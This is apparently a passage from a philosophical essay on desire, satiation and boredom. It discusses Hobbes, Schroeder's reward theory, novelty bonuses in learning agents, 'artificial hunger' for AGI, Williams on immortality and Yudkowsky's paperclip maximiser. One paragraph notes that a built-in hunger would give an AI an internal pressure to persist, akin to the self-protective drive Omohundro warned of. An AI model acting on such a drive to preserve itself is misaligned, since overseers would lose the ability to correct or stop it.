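Thomas Hobbes came closer to describing a drive with no such level. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), he uses "appetite" and "desire" for any movement towards something, and notes that people often restrict "appetite" to hunger and thirst. So for him, whether an unquenchable drive counts as an appetite is a matter of usage. He calls curiosity, the desire to know why and how, a "lust of the mind", and says that the lasting delight of producing knowledge exceeds the brief intensity of bodily pleasure. He also thought that only people have it.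 Butler's monkeys cast some doubt on this, though a monkey that works to see through a door may not want to know why anything happens.

Hobbes describes another limitless desire in chapter 11, where he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He explains that even people who don't hope for greater pleasure and would be content with moderate power may seek more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. On this account, the desire for power is instrumental, and a perfectly secure person might stop seeking it. Security would not end curiosity, which continues because it remains enjoyable. Observing only that both desires last a lifetime would not reveal this difference, which matters to anyone trying to stop one of them.

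### Desire as whatever drives learning

Most theories of desire fit artificial agents badly because they refer to pleasure or to seeing something as good. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) presents one that fits them unusually well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If Nora desires tea, her brain responds to her drinking it by strengthening whatever led up to it. She will usually also reach for the kettle and enjoy the tea, but on this theory those are only common effects of the desire.

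Schroeder identifies desire with the working of the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Carolyn Morillo earlier argued that activity in the same system *is* pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. The evidence now looks better for Schroeder on this point, because some drugs cause pleasure without going through the system, and rats that have lost it still seem to enjoy tastes.

The theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling anything about the weather or being able to move, provided that it could represent sunshine and learn in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept as an account of what anybody means by desire. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that he conflates two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person has deserved or worked for, and it changes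 behaviour because the person expects another. In learning theory, it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Engineers use the word only in something like the second sense, so if the objection is right, their calling a number "reward" gives no reason to think that an agent desires anything.

#### Is a fading bonus a fading desire?

Suppose the reward theory is true and an agent earns a count-based bonus for entering a room, with the bonus shrinking on every visit. A reward theorist could naturally measure a desire's strength by how much learning its fulfilment would cause. On that measure, the agent's desire to enter the room seems to fade as its visits add up.

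This measure needs care because many learning algorithms respond to the difference between the reward and what the agent expected. Somebody who gets exactly the coffee they expected may learn nothing from it and still want coffee as much as ever. The novelty-seeking agent is different because the novelty bonus itself shrinks, before any expectation is subtracted.

A better objection is that the agent never desired the room. A stamp collector who wants one of every stamp won't pay for a second Penny Black, yet her desire to complete the collection is as strong as it was before she bought the first. The agent likewise still earns the full bonus for a new room. On this view, it has one constant desire, for places it has not been, and only the set of those places changes.

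The collector is the better comparison for a standard count-based bonus. A drive that truly faded would resemble the schedule Zhang and colleagues used, under which even completely new reasoning eventually earns less. A graph of the total bonus might look the same in both cases, but offering the agent something new would distinguish them.

However, the collector knows which stamps she lacks. An agent that cannot observe its visit counts may lack the representation of newness that a desire for it would require on Schroeder's theory, so an agent that can observe them is a stronger candidate for having that desire.

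#### The designer's tool

One could also say that the bonus is a training tool and not a desire of the agent's. When a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for sitting, the dog's own brain learns from the reward. The designer of an artificial agent supplies both the bonus and the mechanism that learns from it, and can remove both when training ends.

The origin of a reward system can't settle whether an agent has desires, since a dog has them even though evolution supplied its reward system. Whether the system is still operating matters more. On Schroeder's theory, an agent with frozen weights seems to have no desires, because nothing it encounters drives any learning, even if it keeps opening every door it meets. A sleeping person who wants tea isn't learning much about it either, but could start again on waking, whereas the frozen agent would need somebody to restart its training.

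*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) offers a way to avoid this problem by identifying a desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding, instead of its response when the thing arrives. A frozen network that still estimates future reward might then keep a desire after the bonus had disappeared. A theory based on action would say the agent wants the door open only if it does whatever it believes will open it, such as looking for a key, and doesn't merely push doors by habit. If it only pushed, it would be much like Quinn's man with his radios.

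So if one accepts Schroeder's theory, the bonus is a fair candidate for part of a desire during training. It is a poor one after training, though the trained agent may still want other things.

#### Is hunger itself a desire?

Philosophers who start from the science of reward disagree about whether hunger is a desire, as Matthen (2023) describes in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*. Schroeder attributes a standing desire to keep the body's energy steady to the hypothalamus, and treats hunger as a fleeting desire that derives from it. Patrick Butlin denies that hunger is a desire at all, because it acts less directly than a desire would, by changing what the animal finds rewarding.

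Matthen disagrees with both. Becoming hungry gives someone a reason to eat, and they need no other. The hungry person also weighs that reason against others, as when a professor due at an oral examination puts off lunch. A hungry traveller who finds delicious food down an obscure street is more likely to take that street again, so getting food works as a reward. These are good grounds for calling hunger a desire. But if Butlin is right, the best example of a drive that satiates isn't a desire, and satiation has even less to do with what makes something a desire.

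### Does wanting need a body?

*AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls for much more than a drive that switches off. It claims that present AI systems are "fundamentally unmotivated", however well they reason, because they optimise objectives set by somebody else and face no internal pressure to persist or to care. Living things must keep acting to stay alive because their energy runs out. The paper proposes that artificial general intelligence will need a comparable "artificial hunger" before it can have real agency, direct its own learning or be conscious.

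This view has some merit. Setting a variable called "hunger" to 0.5 puts nothing at risk, as Metoyer's agents showed when they could clear it. But a robot whose battery runs down will stop working, no matter what number its program stores.

A bodily need alone is not enough for desire. Matthen points out that a cold animal shivers automatically, which corrects its temperature without the animal wanting or choosing anything. The body cannot eat automatically, so it has to influence the animal's choices, and desire is a good way to do that when a choice must also take account of danger, taste and what else there is to do. On this argument, hunger serves a bodily need, but it is a desire because of its role in choice and learning. An agent without a metabolism could conceivably have a state that plays the same role for some other goal.

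Not every animal drive has a bodily shortage of its own. Monkeys will work at a puzzle with nothing inside, although they have no bodily shortage that solving it would relieve. This refutes the claim that each want must correspond to a bodily deficit. A defender of *AGI Needs Hunger* could still make the weaker claim that only a creature with something at stake overall can want anything, even to satisfy its curiosity. The monkeys are not a counterexample to this claim, because they all have bodies that can starve, but their behaviour doesn't support it either. Support would have to come from a disputed theory of agency or consciousness.

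A successful artificial hunger would also have a drawback. It would give the agent an internal pressure to persist, which is close to the self-protective tendency that Omohundro warned about, except that the designer would have put it there on purpose.

### Is boredom worth having?

So far satiety has looked like a limit on wanting. In two well-known arguments, the loss of interest is important in its own right, though it serves nearly opposite purposes in them.

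In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. By the time the play begins, everything has become joyless to her, and she refuses to take more of the elixir and dies. Williams thought life would become joyless for anyone whose character stayed much the same, because sooner or later everything that could matter to such a person would already have happened to them. If their character changed enough to keep life interesting, he doubted that they would have reason to want the life ahead. He thought boredom came close to perceiving that one's surroundings have little left to offer, and so was more than a nuisance that a drug might remove.

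*Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) replies that Williams assumes novelty is essential to avoiding boredom, although people can take pleasure in repeated experiences. The philosopher John Martin Fischer had similarly distinguished, in 1994, between pleasures that exhaust themselves and pleasures that a person can repeat indefinitely if they are suitably spaced. A pleasure that fell as 1/√n and never recovered would be down to 0.06 after 300 yearly repetitions. In the minimal model of habituation, by contrast, the response recovers between exposures, so a stimulus that returns after every six intervals still gets a response of 0.98, however many times it has come before. Williams's conclusion requires pleasures that exhaust themselves, but meals, music and company seem mostly to be repeatable.

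Williams can reply that nobody goes on living just to eat. A hungry person wants to eat if they are going to be alive, but hunger may give them no reason to be alive. For that they need what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a piece of work, and those may run out even while eating stays pleasant. This reply rescues part of his argument, but it doesn't show that categorical desires must run out for everyone, because somebody might live for music or for other people and never tire of either. So endless boredom looks like a real risk of an endless life, but one that depends on the person.

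#### An optimiser that doesn't mind repetition

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He thinks people want to tire of playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the colours of the pixels change, but would not want to tire of breathing or of changing their beliefs in response to evidence. In his view, people value a steady supply of novelty at a middle level, where there is still something to learn.

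Yudkowsky denies that every intelligent agent would share this, even though every agent has to divide its time between using what it knows and looking for something better. Evolution may have given people boredom because exploring was useful, but people now value novelty for its own sake. A machine that wanted only paperclips would explore for as long as that led to more paperclips, and then repeat the best method it had found.

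Suppose such a machine has 10,000 days and a method that makes 100 paperclips a day. It can spend a day searching for improvements instead. The first day of search adds 10 paperclips to its daily output, the second adds 5, and each later day adds half as much as the one before. The tenth day of search still yields about 195 extra paperclips over the remaining time, more than the roughly 120 the machine would have made that day. An eleventh would yield only about 98, so the machine searches for ten days and then repeats the same method for the remaining 9,990.

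One commenter on the post objected that this machine stops exploring only because it has found everything there was to find. While much remains unexplored, an efficient searcher has to avoid going over the same ground, and from outside that avoidance looks like boredom. Boredom would then be useful for almost any goal, not peculiar to humans. The objection is serious because real environments change. If new improvements became possible every year, the machine would start searching again every year.

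Even so, the paperclip maximiser would search only when searching was worth the lost paperclips. People, by contrast, get bored in a bare room even when there is nothing to find, and may take up a hobby that leads nowhere. The objection shows that many optimisers would sometimes act as if bored. But Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the claim that they would not mind repetition once it had become the best policy, which the objection does not refute. His account of people is more open to doubt. Another commenter pointed out that plenty of people seem happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and suspected that the taste for constant learning was Yudkowsky's own.
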